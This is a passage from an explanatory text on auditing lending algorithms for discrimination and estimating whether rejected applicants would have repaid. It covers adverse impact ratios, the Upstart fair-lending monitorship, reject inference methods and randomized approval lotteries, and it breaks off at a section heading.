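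Lenders often try to prevent discrimination by keeping race and sex out of a model's inputs. Gillis (2022), in *The Input Fallacy*, argues that this gives false comfort with machine learning, and that regulators should test the outcomes of lending algorithms instead. The most common outcome test is the adverse impact ratio:

adverse impact ratio = approval rate of the protected group / approval rate of the comparison group

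Suppose model A's 7,000 approvals went to 5,800 of 8,000 applicants in one group (72.5%) and 1,200 of 2,000 in a smaller group (60%). The ratio of the approval rates is 60 / 72.5, or 0.83. Under a rule of thumb from US employment regulation, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning. In its 2022 review, Relman Colfax flagged ratios below 0.90, but only if the gap was too large to put down to chance. Model A would pass the 0.80 test but fail Relman Colfax's.

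If model B approved 400 people from the larger group and 100 from the smaller one, both approval rates would be 5% and its ratio would be a perfect 1.00, but it would deny 1,900 of the 2,000 people in the smaller group, compared with 800 under model A. Model A could also reach a ratio of 1.00 by denying another 1,000 people in the larger group, without approving anyone else in the smaller one. Reports should therefore show both approval rates beside the ratio.

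To compare interest rates, Relman Colfax divided the difference between the two groups' average rates by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely rates vary across all borrowers. It investigated further when the result exceeded 0.30.

Coots and colleagues object that a low ratio may reflect differences in creditworthiness. Nat Hoopes of Upstart, the platform that Relman Colfax reviewed, told American Banker that the ratio also depends on who applies. A lender that attracts many applicants with weak credit records, he argued, may approve more minority borrowers than its rivals and still have a worse ratio. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Relman Colfax's last report of that review, warns that a good ratio can be meaningless, because marketing may screen out disadvantaged people before they apply. Relman Colfax treated a low ratio as a reason to look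 for a fairer model, not as proof of illegal discrimination. It did not adjust for creditworthiness at this stage, because even a legitimate criterion may have a less harmful substitute.

Another option is to compare approval rates only among people who would repay, which shows whether the model rejects good borrowers more often in one group than in another. Alcarva found a gap of 16.5 percentage points on this measure that disadvantaged a marginalized ethnic and socioeconomic group, although the model did not use sensitive characteristics.

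Comparing default rates across groups is an alternative, but it can mislead. Suppose a lender estimates risk perfectly and denies every applicant whose risk of default is above 13.8%. In one group, half of the approved borrowers have a 2% risk and half have 4%, so the group's default rate is 3%. In the other, half have a 4% risk and half have 12%, so the rate is 8%. An auditor might conclude that the lender held the first group to a stricter standard, even though it applied the same threshold to everyone. Gaebler and Goel (2024) describe a similar false inference in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*. Economists call this problem inframarginality. It arises because the default rate averages the risk of everyone below the threshold, while only the risk of people near the threshold indicates where the threshold is.

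### Testing for discrimination through profit

The economist Gary Becker suggested comparing profits instead. If a lender charges each borrower an interest rate that matches the risk, its loans should earn about the same return in every group. An unusually high return from one group suggests that the lender has overcharged that group.

Coots and colleagues, a team from Stanford and Harvard, applied this test to 79,251 three-year personal loans that an American online platform made in 2019. The platform had no record of borrowers' race or sex, so it estimated them from names and home areas. The researchers pooled each group's monthly payments and calculated the internal rate of return, the yearly interest rate at which the payments are worth the amount lent.

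Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. For their risk, Black borrowers and men had therefore received relatively cheap loans, and women relatively expensive ones.

The team checked two innocent explanations for the gaps in returns. The first was that a cautious lender might accept lower returns on safer loans, but this lender's target returns for Black borrowers and men were among the highest. The second was that those groups may have shopped around more and accepted only good offers, but the gaps remained when the researchers estimated returns as if everyone had taken the first loan they requested and qualified for.

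Their preferred explanation is poor calibration. The lender withheld its risk score, so they built a substitute from the same variables. The substitute underestimated Black borrowers' risk and slightly overestimated women's. Among borrowers who paid the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men, which suggests that the lender's real score had similar errors.

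Adding estimated race and sex to the substitute model fixed its calibration for every group. Yet its AUC rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, well within the margin of error, so a lender comparing the two models by AUC would have no reason to prefer either. The corrected model would cut approval rates by about three percentage points for Black applicants and raise them by 1.5 points for women. Coots and colleagues present the corrected model only as an illustration, because they read US law as forbidding lenders to use it.

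The profit test covers only loans that the lender made, so it can miss excessive denials. Coots and colleagues give the example of a lender that rejects some minority applicants at random and offers fair terms to the rest. That lender would earn equal returns across groups and pass the test. An auditor can use the test to find unfair prices but also needs approval rates to investigate unfair denials.

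### The Upstart dispute

A search may turn up a model that treats groups more equally but predicts slightly less well. Upstart and its monitor spent years on the question of how much worse such a model's predictions can be before the lender can fairly refuse it, and they never agreed.

Upstart's model uses unusual information, including applicants' education. In 2020 two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, raised concerns that this could harm communities of color. The groups and Upstart appointed Relman Colfax as an independent monitor, at Upstart's expense. The monitor found an adverse impact ratio below 0.90 for Black applicants. Under the American legal doctrine it applied, the next step was to look for a less discriminatory model that would still meet the company's legitimate needs.

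Upstart judged its models mainly by one confidential error score, which combines mistakes in predicting default and early repayment. Relman Colfax tried different variables and settings and found two alternatives of interest. Model 2's error score was 4.8 points worse than the existing model's. It would have increased accepted loans by 3.7% and cut the expected profit of Upstart's lenders and investors by 3.6%. Model 4 would have brought every group Relman Colfax tested to a ratio of at least 0.90 and increased accepted loans by 10.5%, but its score was 15.3 points worse and it would have cut expected profit by 12.2%.

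The monitor based its tolerance on the uncertainty in the existing model's score. It divided past borrowers into five parts, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until it had tested the model on every part. The average score had a standard error of 10 points, so repeating the exercise would give a score within 10 points about two-thirds of the time. The monitor reasoned that Upstart had accepted this uncertainty when it adopted the model, so it should also accept a fairer model whose score fell within the same range. Model 2's score was within that range, but model 4's was not.

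Upstart instead compared the two models directly. It tested both on the same parts of the data at least 15 times and checked whether the difference between them was statistically distinguishable from zero. By that standard, an alternative has to match the existing model. Upstart argued that it could not accept a looser standard because it depends on lenders and investors who are very sensitive to accuracy. Hoopes told American Banker that bank regulators had shown no sign of accepting less accurate default predictions, and recalled the subprime mortgage crisis, when some lenders hardly cared whether borrowers could repay.

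Upstart's method is better at establishing whether a difference exists, because an unusually difficult batch of borrowers raises both models' errors and largely cancels out, while the monitor's range includes that shared variation. The monitor's range also shrinks as testing increases, so a lender could get a more generous tolerance by testing less. With Upstart's 15 or more tests, the range was roughly 5 points, which model 2 would only just have met. But with enough data, Upstart's method can find a difference too small to matter. The existing model also has an advantage, because its developers tuned it to do well on the score being compared.

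The monitor offered some evidence that the 4.8-point difference doesn't matter in practice. It trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a fairer alternative on loans from before December 2018. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on held-out loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, where it did better in two of five groups of borrowers. However, some information from the later loans had influenced the choice of variables, so this was not a clean test of performance on future loans. Model 2 was also virtually identical to the existing model at predicting default alone. But a 3.6% fall in profit would matter to many investors if it happened.

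That profit estimate assumes that the existing model's predictions are exactly right. The monitor knew they were not, and its tests suggested that the model overpredicted defaults. The error score is also flawed because it covers only people whom Upstart approved, so it leaves out any good borrowers whom the existing model wrongly denied. Requiring a challenger to match the existing model on that score therefore favors the existing model by ignoring its wrongful denials, the kind of error that a deny-everyone model makes most often.

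The monitor never formally recommended model 2, because Upstart had updated its own model before the analysis was finished. Upstart adopted most of the other recommendations, including the 0.90 cut-off, but refused the tolerance. According to a joint statement on Upstart's website, the company proposed its own alternative, and the monitor did not validate its claimed benefits. Hoopes stressed, in American Banker's *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, that nobody had found unfair discrimination in the model. The monitor had drawn no legal conclusion. In 2024 Relman Colfax conceded that a court might side with Upstart, but warned that under an exact-match rule lenders would rarely if ever adopt a fairer model, and that elaborate testing could become "window-dressing".

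Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, had already put the choice into a formula. A lender considers every model whose error satisfies

error of the alternative ≤ (1 + δ) × error of the current model

and picks the one with the smallest gap between groups. Upstart's position amounts to setting δ at zero, while the monitor wanted something larger. Coston and colleagues argue that lenders find it easier to name a tolerable loss of performance, such as an acceptable default rate, than a tolerable gap between groups. If the lender does use a default rate, it needs an approval floor as well, or the set of acceptable models will include some that deny nearly everyone.

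The choice of current model matters as much as δ. In Alcarva's more recent tests, a neural network had a higher AUC than logistic regression (0.792 against 0.734) but a lower ratio of approval rates between groups (0.58 against 0.67). Adversarial debiasing, in which a second model looks for disparities so that the first can learn to reduce them, produced a ratio of 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765. A lender moving from the logistic regression to the debiased model would gain on both measures, so even an exact-match rule would allow the change. A lender already using the neural network would lose 2.7 points of AUC and could reject the fairer model under the same rule.

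## Estimating whether rejected applicants would have repaid

When a lender tests a new model on its past loans, the test leaves out everyone the old policy turned away. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), with bail as one example. If a judge doesn't release a defendant, the court never learns whether that person would have returned. Judges choose whom to release partly for reasons no database records, so the released defendants aren't a random sample. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same obstacle for current AI systems, where the data for testing an improvement come from the decision system that people want to improve. In lending, the methods for estimating the missing outcomes are called reject inference.

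Collecting more loans under the same approval policy doesn't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example with roughly these proportions. Suppose 10,000 people with identical records apply, the lender approves 2,500 of them, and half of those default. If the other 7,500 would all have repaid, the base rate of default among all applicants is 12.5%. If they would all have defaulted, it is 87.5%. The lender's records would be the same either way. With a million such applicants, the lender would know more precisely that half of its approved borrowers default, but the base rate could still be anywhere between 12.5% and 87.5%.

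Retraining on new loans has the same limitation. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, simulated a lender that retrained its model after each of 500 batches of applications. The model improved as loans accumulated but stayed worse than one trained on all applicants. On average, the borrowers it approved defaulted about six percentage points more often than those the other model approved.

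### Recorded and unrecorded reasons for denial

How far a lender can correct for the missing outcomes depends on why it denied people. If the lender based every decision on a scorecard and kept all the scorecard's inputs, it can fully explain each denial from its records. It can then use an approved applicant's outcome to estimate whether a denied applicant with the same features would have repaid.

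Records often don't show every reason an applicant did or didn't get a loan. A loan officer may hear something worrying in an interview. Staff may reject people with court judgments that the model's data don't include, or a privacy rule may force the lender to delete a variable that an older scorecard used. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, point out that an applicant may also decline an approved loan because a rival bank made a better offer, so the first bank never learns whether that person would have repaid.

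Their framework shows what unrecorded reasons do to a prediction. For applicants with the same recorded features,

true risk = m + d × g

where m is the default rate among those approved, d is the share denied, and g is the difference between the default rate the denied group would have had and m. Suppose a loan officer approves 600 of 1,000 such applicants and 5% of them default, while 15% of the 400 denied would have defaulted. The true risk is 5% + 0.4 × 10 points, or 9%, but a model trained on the approved loans would predict 5% for everyone. If the officer's hunches were worthless, g would be zero and the model would be right. If the officer turned away good applicants out of prejudice, g could be negative, and the denied group would be safer than the approved one.

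A tester can't determine g from approved loans alone. Kozodoi and colleagues note that lenders usually can't tell from their data which situation they are in, so the tester has to find out how people made the decisions and how often they overrode the scorecard.

Complete records don't help estimate whether a group of applicants would have repaid if the lender approved none of them. Mansouri studied 390,644 applications to the LendingClub platform in 2012. Of these, 180,903 had a recorded credit score below 660, the platform's minimum, and none of those applicants got a loan. Any estimate of whether they would have repaid extrapolates from people with better scores.

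### Methods that rely on recorded features

The simplest approach is to test the model only on approved loans. This requires no data beyond those loans and their outcomes, but the resulting estimates can be far too optimistic. In Kozodoi and colleagues' simulation, tests on approved loans predicted a default rate of about 1.4%, but about 21% of borrowers defaulted when the model chose them from all new applicants.

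Some testers also use a model trained on approved loans to score rejected applicants. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, did this for 264 applicants. The model rated 256 as high risk, eight as medium and none as low, and the study concluded that the rejections "were not arbitrary". But nobody observed whether any of the 264 would have repaid. The model's ratings match the lender's past decisions, but they could match just as well if both were too strict.

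Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that a tester can't detect one kind of discrimination from approved loans alone. This is the gap between groups in approval rates among people who would repay, described in an earlier section. Every good borrower in the approved loans was approved, so the rate is 100% for each group and the gap is always zero.

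**Reweighting** counts some approved loans more heavily so that the approved loans together resemble all applicants. The tester estimates each applicant's chance of approval, which requires the recorded features of denied applicants too, and weights each approved loan by one divided by that chance. If the lender approved 80% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed ones, each salaried borrower counts as 1.25 applicants and each self-employed borrower as five. The tester then recalculates the usual measures with these weights.

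The result is misleading if officers approved the self-employed borrowers because of something reassuring that isn't in the records, because each borrower then stands in for four people who may not have had it. The estimate is also unstable when the chance of approval is small. A single default by a borrower who had a 1% chance of approval counts as a hundred defaults.

**Imputation** fills in an outcome for each rejected applicant, and the lender then trains or tests its model on the enlarged data. The crudest method labels every rejected applicant a defaulter, which builds the old policy's strictness into the new model. "Hard cut-off" labeling uses a model trained on approved loans to predict each rejected applicant's risk, and labels those above a set level as defaulters. "Parceling" groups rejected applicants into bands by predicted risk and assigns defaults at a chosen rate within each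 band. If 10% of approved borrowers in a band defaulted, the analyst might assume that rejected applicants are 1.5 times as likely to default and label 15% of them as defaulters. This adjustment can account for unrecorded reasons for rejection, but only if the analyst guesses its size correctly.

Imputed outcomes are mostly the old model's predictions, even though they look like data, so training on them can reinforce that model's errors. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) cites a finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that, over a cycle of retraining, such methods can raise accuracy while recall collapses. Recall is the share of the cases a model should find that it does find. The accurate models that caught no defaulters had the same problem.

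Imputation can also create or hide a gap between groups. Valdrighi and colleagues show that, when a tester compares the share of each group that would repay,

measured gap = true gap + (r₁ × e₁ − r₀ × e₀)

where r is a group's rejection rate and e is the average error in the repayment rate imputed to its rejected members. Suppose the imputation understates repayment by 10 percentage points in both groups, but the lender rejects 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 0. The measured repayment rates will be too low by six points and two points, so an equal error makes group 1 look four points worse by comparison.

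Kozodoi and colleagues designed a more cautious version. It first discards the rejected applicants who differ most from approved borrowers, because predictions for them are unreliable, and those who differ least, because they add little information. A simple model then labels only the applicants with the highest and lowest predicted risks, marking more as defaulters than repayers. A more powerful model trains on the enlarged data, and the process repeats until its estimated performance stops improving.

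### Methods that allow for unrecorded reasons

The economist James Heckman published a correction for selective samples in 1979. Applied to lending, it uses every applicant's features, the lender's decision on each application, and the outcomes of the approved loans. One equation predicts approval, another predicts default, and the method estimates how the unexplained parts of approval and default are related. If applicants who were approved despite a low predicted chance of approval default less often than their records suggest, the loan officers probably had information missing from those records. The correction therefore raises the predicted risk of the people they denied.

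The usual Heckman model assumes that the unexplained parts of approval and default follow a bell curve. It works best with a variable that affects approval but not repayment, such as whether the lender was short of funds that month. It can fail badly when most decisions follow an accurate scorecard, because approval and default then depend on almost the same information. In Kozodoi and colleagues' simulation, a Heckman model beat their cautious imputation only when people overrode more than about 20% of the scorecard's decisions.

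In *Deep Heckman for Loan Evaluation* (2025), Cong, Guo and colleagues use deep learning to model approval, repayment and the correlation between them together. They report that their method significantly outperformed the alternatives on data from a peer-to-peer lender and generalized better across all applicants. But only funded loans had outcomes, so a lender considering the method should ask how anyone could measure its accuracy for rejected applicants.

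In 2013, Bücker and colleagues applied a correction for unrecorded selection to 9,780 credit applications at a German bank, which had approved 4,000 of them and recorded 169 defaults. *The price of a weak shadow variable*, by one of the same researchers, reproduces that analysis and concludes that the data can't determine the quantity being corrected.

**Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers** uses existing differences in how often a lender's officers approve loans. Suppose a bank assigns applications to loan officers at random. Lee approves 90 of 100 applicants, and nine default. Stone approves 70 of 100, and five default. Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, called contraction, starts with Lee's 90 loans because their outcomes are known. The model then denies the 20 it ranks as riskiest, leaving 70, the same number Stone approved. If only three of those defaulted, the model chose better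 than Stone did. The method can't assess a policy more lenient than Lee's, such as approving 95 applicants.

Random assignment also limits the possible base rate. Nine of Lee's 100 applicants defaulted and ten have unknown outcomes, so between 9% and 19% would have defaulted. The same calculation for Stone gives 5% to 35%. Both officers' applicants came from the same pool, so, apart from chance differences, the base rate must lie between 9% and 19%. Rambachan and colleagues derive bounds of this kind. Other researchers extrapolate to an imaginary officer who approves everyone. For example, a straight line through Lee's and Stone's results reaches 11 defaults at 100 approvals. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (*Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, 2025) used differences between New York City bail judges to correct for missing outcomes, which made their algorithms' predictions more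 accurate.

Chen, Li and Mao set out the conditions in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023). The decision-makers must differ systematically in how they treat similar cases, and the assignment of cases must not depend on unrecorded features. A bank that sends its difficult applications to a senior officer violates the second condition. A lender that decides every application with one program and one threshold fails the first, because it has no other decision-maker to compare.

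Changes in a bank's leniency over time can sometimes substitute for differences between loan officers. Blattner and Nelson found in *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) that American banks lend more just before regulators examine how well they serve their local communities. These extra loans show how borderline applicants repay, but reveal little about applicants who fall far short of the usual threshold.

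**Credit-bureau files** can show how rejected applicants handled their other debts. Blattner and Nelson used TransUnion records on 50 million Americans. They counted people as rejected for a mortgage if a mortgage lender had checked their file but no new mortgage appeared within three quarters, which would also include people who changed their minds. In place of mortgage default, they measured whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity credit line within two years of applying. More than 90% of applicants had at least one other credit product. Counting any missed card payment would have identified more of the people who default on mortgages, but also many who don't.

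Blattner and Nelson used these substitute outcomes to test a widely used credit score on rejected applicants as well as approved ones. Its AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else. Fitting a separate model for each group barely narrowed the gap, which came mostly from thinner or otherwise less informative credit files.

The method is least useful for applicants with no other debts, including many with thin credit files. A denied applicant may also keep up with car payments because there is no mortgage to pay. The tester has to assume that repayment of other debts predicts repayment of the loan as well for rejected applicants as for approved ones. Suppose that 10% of approved borrowers default on either the loan or another debt but not both, and that 12% of rejected applicants defaulted on another debt. Even if the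 10% figure also holds for rejected applicants, between 2% and 22% of them might have defaulted on the loan they were denied.

### How much the methods gain

Kozodoi and colleagues tested several methods on a sample of 1,967 loans that Monedo, an online lender, had approved at random in Spain. In that sample, 66% of borrowers defaulted, compared with 39% of those Monedo had approved in the normal way. The table shows how models trained with each method performed on the random sample, with default rates averaged over approval rates from 20% to 40%.

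| How the researchers treated rejected applicants in training | AUC | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Labeled all as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Heckman-type model, one-step version | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| Labeled them by credit-bureau score | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Hard cut-off | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Heckman-type model, two-step version | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Parceling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
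| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Cautious imputation | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The best method lowered the default rate by 1.8 percentage points, and several did worse than ignoring rejected applicants. These results fit long-standing doubts about reject inference. Hand and Henley asked in the title of a 1993 paper whether it could ever work, and Chen and Astebro questioned its value in 2001. In 2004 Crook and Banasik found that the gain from reweighting shrinks as lenders approve more people. In most studies, researchers have also tested their methods on approved loans, which can't show whether predictions for rejected applicants improved. Kozodoi and colleagues themselves say reject inference has modest potential to improve a scorecard.

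They found that rejected applicants were more useful for testing a model than for training it. Their method starts with approved and rejected applications from the same period, in the proportions the lender normally sees. It assigns each rejected applicant a probability of default, taken from the score the lender used at the time or from the lender's current model. It then draws a random outcome for each rejected applicant, so a person with a 30% risk defaults in about three draws out of ten. It calculates the chosen measure for the whole set, then repeats the draw and calculation until the average result settles.

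On Monedo's data, using approved loans alone gave a typical error of 0.123 in the estimated AUC and 3.6 percentage points in the estimated default rate. The new method cut these errors to 0.011 and 1.3 points. Reweighting slightly increased the AUC error, to 0.128, and slightly reduced the default rate error, to 3.2 points. In the simulation, the new method cut the error in the default rate from 20 points to nine, which is still large.

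Kozodoi and colleagues also estimated that a lender could gain up to 5.7 cents per dollar lent by using the method to choose its approval rate, compared with up to 2.1 cents from cautious imputation in training. They report respective gains of $29.27 and $2.97 per loan, on an average loan of $375, but $29.27 is nearly eight cents per dollar, which exceeds the stated maximum. The estimates also depend on invented loan amounts and interest rates, and on data from a single lender that employed three of the five authors at the time.

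The method can hide excessive denials if the old scorecard overestimated a group's risk. Suppose the scorecard gave applicants with little credit history a 40% risk of default when their true risk was 10%. In the simulated outcomes, 40% of them would default, so a better model that approved them would appear to take too much risk. Kozodoi and colleagues found that even poor starting probabilities gave better estimates than ignoring rejected applicants, but that result is an average and doesn't guarantee better estimates for a group that the old scorecard consistently misjudged.

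### Ranges instead of single estimates

A tester can also state a range for how much denied applicants might differ from approved ones, then calculate every result consistent with that range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) does this when decision-makers may have seen information that isn't in the records. It gives a single estimate only under the assumption that the records explain the decisions and every type of applicant had some chance of approval.

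Mansouri states the limit in terms of odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The tester chooses a number Γ (gamma) and assumes that, among people with the same recorded features, the odds of default for those with hidden outcomes are at most Γ times the observed odds and at least 1/Γ times them. If p is the observed probability of default, the hidden probability lies between

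p / (p + Γ(1 − p)) and Γp / (1 − p + Γp)

If p is 0.5, the observed odds are 1. With Γ at 2, the hidden odds lie between 1/2 and 2, so the hidden probability is between 1/3 and 2/3. With Γ at 1, the hidden and observed probabilities are equal.

Suppose 10% of a lender's approved self-employed borrowers default. With Γ at 2, between 5.3% and 18.2% of the denied applicants with the same features would have defaulted. The break-even point in the previous section was 13.8%, so the lender can't tell whether lending to them would have been profitable. The loans would have been profitable on average if Γ were no higher than 1.44. The lender's staff can then debate whether the officers' private information could have made more difference than that, which is more useful than debating whether the denied applicants were "bad risks".

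Rambachan and colleagues did a similar analysis of 372,346 personal loan applications at Commonwealth Bank of Australia, about a third of which became loans. They limited the ratio of unfunded to funded applicants' default rates, rather than the ratio of their odds. If unfunded applicants were no riskier than funded ones with the same features, a credit score the researchers built had an AUC of 0.637. If unfunded applicants could be up to 1.5 times as likely to default, the AUC could be anything from 0.575 to 0.705. The score's average squared error was 24% larger for applicants with below-median incomes than for the rest. Anyone claiming that there was no such gap among all applicants would have to argue that unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones.

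Mansouri applies the odds limit to a model's worst predictions, because the largest errors may be among people whose outcomes nobody saw. The measure is the average of the largest squared prediction errors, such as the worst 5%. More data narrows the resulting range only to a point. In simulations that used the worst 25%, the width of the reported range shrank from 0.614 to 0.147 as the sample grew from 1,000 to 100,000. About 0.095 of that width came from the missing outcomes and stayed the same at every sample size.

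Missing outcomes can change which model looks best. On LendingClub's approved loans, a model that gave extra weight to defaults had the smallest worst-case errors of three candidates, averaging 0.661. When Mansouri estimated the errors for all applicants with Γ at 1, the same model had the largest, at 0.813, compared with 0.733 for the best model. These estimates rely on extrapolation to the many applicants with scores below 660.

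To check the method, Mansouri took LendingClub loans with known results and created 20 test sets, each hiding about 55% of the results in a way that made the true Γ equal to 3. When the analysis wrongly set Γ at 1, it ranked every pair of models but got 16 of 120 comparisons wrong. With Γ at 3, it ranked 37 of 60 pairs at the worst-5% level, all correctly, and left the other 23 undecided. Before Mansouri widened the ranges to allow for sampling error, they missed the true value in six to nine of the 20 sets for each model, even with the correct Γ. With any tested Γ below 2, they missed it every time.

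A narrow range also doesn't prove that a model is good. A program that predicts a 50% risk for everyone has a squared error of 0.25 whether people repay or default, so its range has zero width. Its worst 5% of errors also average 0.25, far below the roughly 0.85 of the trained models in one of Mansouri's experiments. Only the average error over all borrowers, about 0.135 for the trained models, shows that they predict better. Worst-case error therefore needs to be used alongside another measure, as does the default rate.

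If the range is too wide to support a decision, the lender can try to recover some of the hidden outcomes. Mansouri's method ranks them by how uncertain each outcome is and how much the model's large errors would change depending on it, divided by the cost of recovering it. In the LendingClub experiment, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median 61% of the ambiguity, compared with 16% when outcomes were chosen at random. Those figures apply to one fixed model with Γ at 3.

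The experiment could reveal those results because the borrowers had already repaid or defaulted. A denied applicant never had the loan, so there is no repayment record. As Mansouri acknowledges, learning about loans that a lender never made takes an experiment or further assumptions about cause and effect. The ranking could still suggest which denied applicants would be most informative, but the lender would have to lend to them to see whether they repaid.

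## Approving some rejected applicants at random to learn how they repay

A lender can find out how denied applicants repay by lending to a few of them. It randomly selects some of the people its model has denied, approves them and tracks who defaults. Because these borrowers, called a random approval sample, were chosen at random, their default rate estimates the rate for everyone in the pool they were drawn from, even if past decisions rested on reasons that nobody recorded.

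The method costs money and leads some people into default. The main reason to use it is still that wrongful denials tend to go uncorrected without it.

### How a denied group stays denied

Suppose a lender's first records contain a few self-employed borrowers, all of whom defaulted. A model trained on those records denies every self-employed applicant. Next year's records therefore contain no self-employed borrowers who repaid, and the retrained model denies the group again.

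Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023) simulated this feedback loop in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*. Their lender received 100 new applications in each of 12 rounds, approved anyone with a predicted chance of repayment above 50%, and retrained its model on all its loans after every round. One group made up 15% of applicants. Before the first round, the researchers removed from the starting data every member of that group who had repaid. The lender then never approved anyone from the group.

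| Starting data | Observed AUC (loans on record) | True AUC (all applicants) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative | 0.811 | 0.660 |
| Representative | 0.795 | 0.756 |

A validator who had only the loan records would have preferred the model that shut the group out.

A brief policy change can start the same loop. In another run, Chien and colleagues changed the approval criteria for the first round only, and the group got no loans in any later round. The observed AUC was 0.790 and the true AUC was 0.638. A lender that tightens its threshold for one bad year could, in principle, keep excluding some applicants long after relaxing it.

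The researchers then had the lender approve 1% of denied applicants at random in each round. Averaged over ten repetitions, the group's approval rate rose from zero to 14.6% and the true AUC rose from 0.671 to 0.738. The observed AUC fell slightly, from 0.795 to 0.783, so the same validator would have concluded that the model had got worse. The random approvals only partly fixed the problem, since with representative starting data the lender approved 58.6% of the group and the true AUC was 0.777. These populations are small and invented, so the effects may differ in size at a real lender.

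Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that a model retrained only on approved applicants can end up as far from the best available model as its settings allow. In their example, 90% of applicants have one value of a feature, 10% have the other, and everybody repays. A model that starts with a slight preference for the 10% approves only them. All of them repay, so retraining strengthens the preference to its maximum, although the best available model would give the feature no weight.

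Keeping older loans in the training data doesn't help much, because those records leave out mostly the same people. In the same paper's lending simulation, training on approved loans from the last three rounds gave almost the same results as training on the latest round alone.

### Who enters the lottery, and how many loans to make

A lender should leave some denied applicants out of the lottery, such as those it suspects of fraud, those whose identity it cannot confirm and those who plainly could not afford the repayments. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) describes a digital lender in Nigeria that kept its fraud checks when it approved applicants regardless of credit score. The lottery's results apply only to people who could have won, so the lender should report what share of its denials the lottery covered.

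The number of loans determines how precise the answer is. Model A, from the earlier example, denies 3,000 of 10,000 applicants, of whom 650 would default, or 21.7%. The lender doesn't know this figure, so it approves 200 of the 3,000 at random. With a true default rate p and n loans, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.217 × 0.783 / 200) = 0.057

or 5.7 percentage points. A typical sample would contain about 43 defaults and give a range of 16% to 27%. All of that range is above the lender's break-even rate of 13.8%, so the evidence supports denying these applicants on average.

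The expected profit on each of these loans is 800 − 5,800 × 0.217, a loss of about $457. The 200 loans would lose about $91,000, or 2.6% of model A's $3.57 million profit. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many loans and cost about $365,000.

The average default risk among the 3,000 people denied combines two groups, 2,000 people with a 15% risk and 1,000 with a 35% risk. The lender would lose an average of $70 per loan to the safer group and $1,230 per loan to the riskier one. About 133 of the 200 loans would go to the safer group, giving a range of roughly 9% to 21% for its default rate. That range includes the break-even rate of 13.8%, so the lender still wouldn't know whether to lend to this group. Telling 15% from 13.8% would take about 3,400 loans, more than the 2,000 people in the group.

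Default rates are even harder to estimate for smaller groups. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 have thin credit files and a true default rate of only 8%, which the model overestimates. The lottery would pick about 20 of them. Even if all 20 repaid, the lender could not be confident that the group was worth approving, because a group with a 14% default rate would produce the same result about one time in twenty. If the lender approved 150 of the 300 instead, the margin of error would be about 4.3 points, and the whole range of likely default rates would typically fall below the break-even rate. Those 150 loans would also earn about $50,000, since testing a group loses money only if the denials were right on average.

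### Unequal chances and how to weight them

The lender can reduce its losses by giving riskier applicants a smaller chance of approval. Suppose it approves 160 of the 2,000 people with a 15% risk of default and 40 of the 1,000 with a 35% risk. The expected loss falls from $91,000 to about $60,000, while the margin of error for the estimated default rate of all 3,000 rises only from 5.7 to 6.2 percentage points.

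The borrowers no longer represent the denied applicants in their true proportions, so the analyst weights each borrower by 1 divided by their chance of selection, as in the previous section. Here the lender doesn't have to guess those chances, because it set them. The table shows the calculation for a sample in which defaults turn out exactly as expected.

| Risk | Denied | Approved by lottery | Chance of selection | Weight | Defaults | Weighted defaults |
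|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2,000 | 160 | 8% | 12.5 | 24 | 300 |
| 35% | 1,000 | 40 | 4% | 25 | 14 | 350 |
| Total | 3,000 | 200 | – | – | 38 | 650 |

Without weights, the estimated default rate among rejected applicants would be 38 / 200, or 19%, which is too low. With weights, it is 650 / 3,000, or 21.7%. Model A's approved applicants have a weight of one because all of them got loans. Adding their 350 defaults to the 650 gives the otherwise unknown base rate, which is 1,000 / 10,000, or 10%, with a margin of about 1.8 points.

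Chien and colleagues also tested a lottery that favored the riskiest applicants, because they reasoned that people close to the threshold may be approved anyway after the next retraining, while people far from it will not. They write that this lottery approved more of the excluded group than an equal-chance lottery in every setting, but their results show this in only five of eight. In one of the other three, it approved 1.2% of the group, compared with 12.3% for the equal-chance lottery. Favoring the riskiest applicants works when the model has badly misjudged a group, but it is the most expensive choice if the model is right.

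Whatever the chances, every eligible applicant needs one above zero. Someone who could never have won can't be represented by any weight.

### Running the lottery

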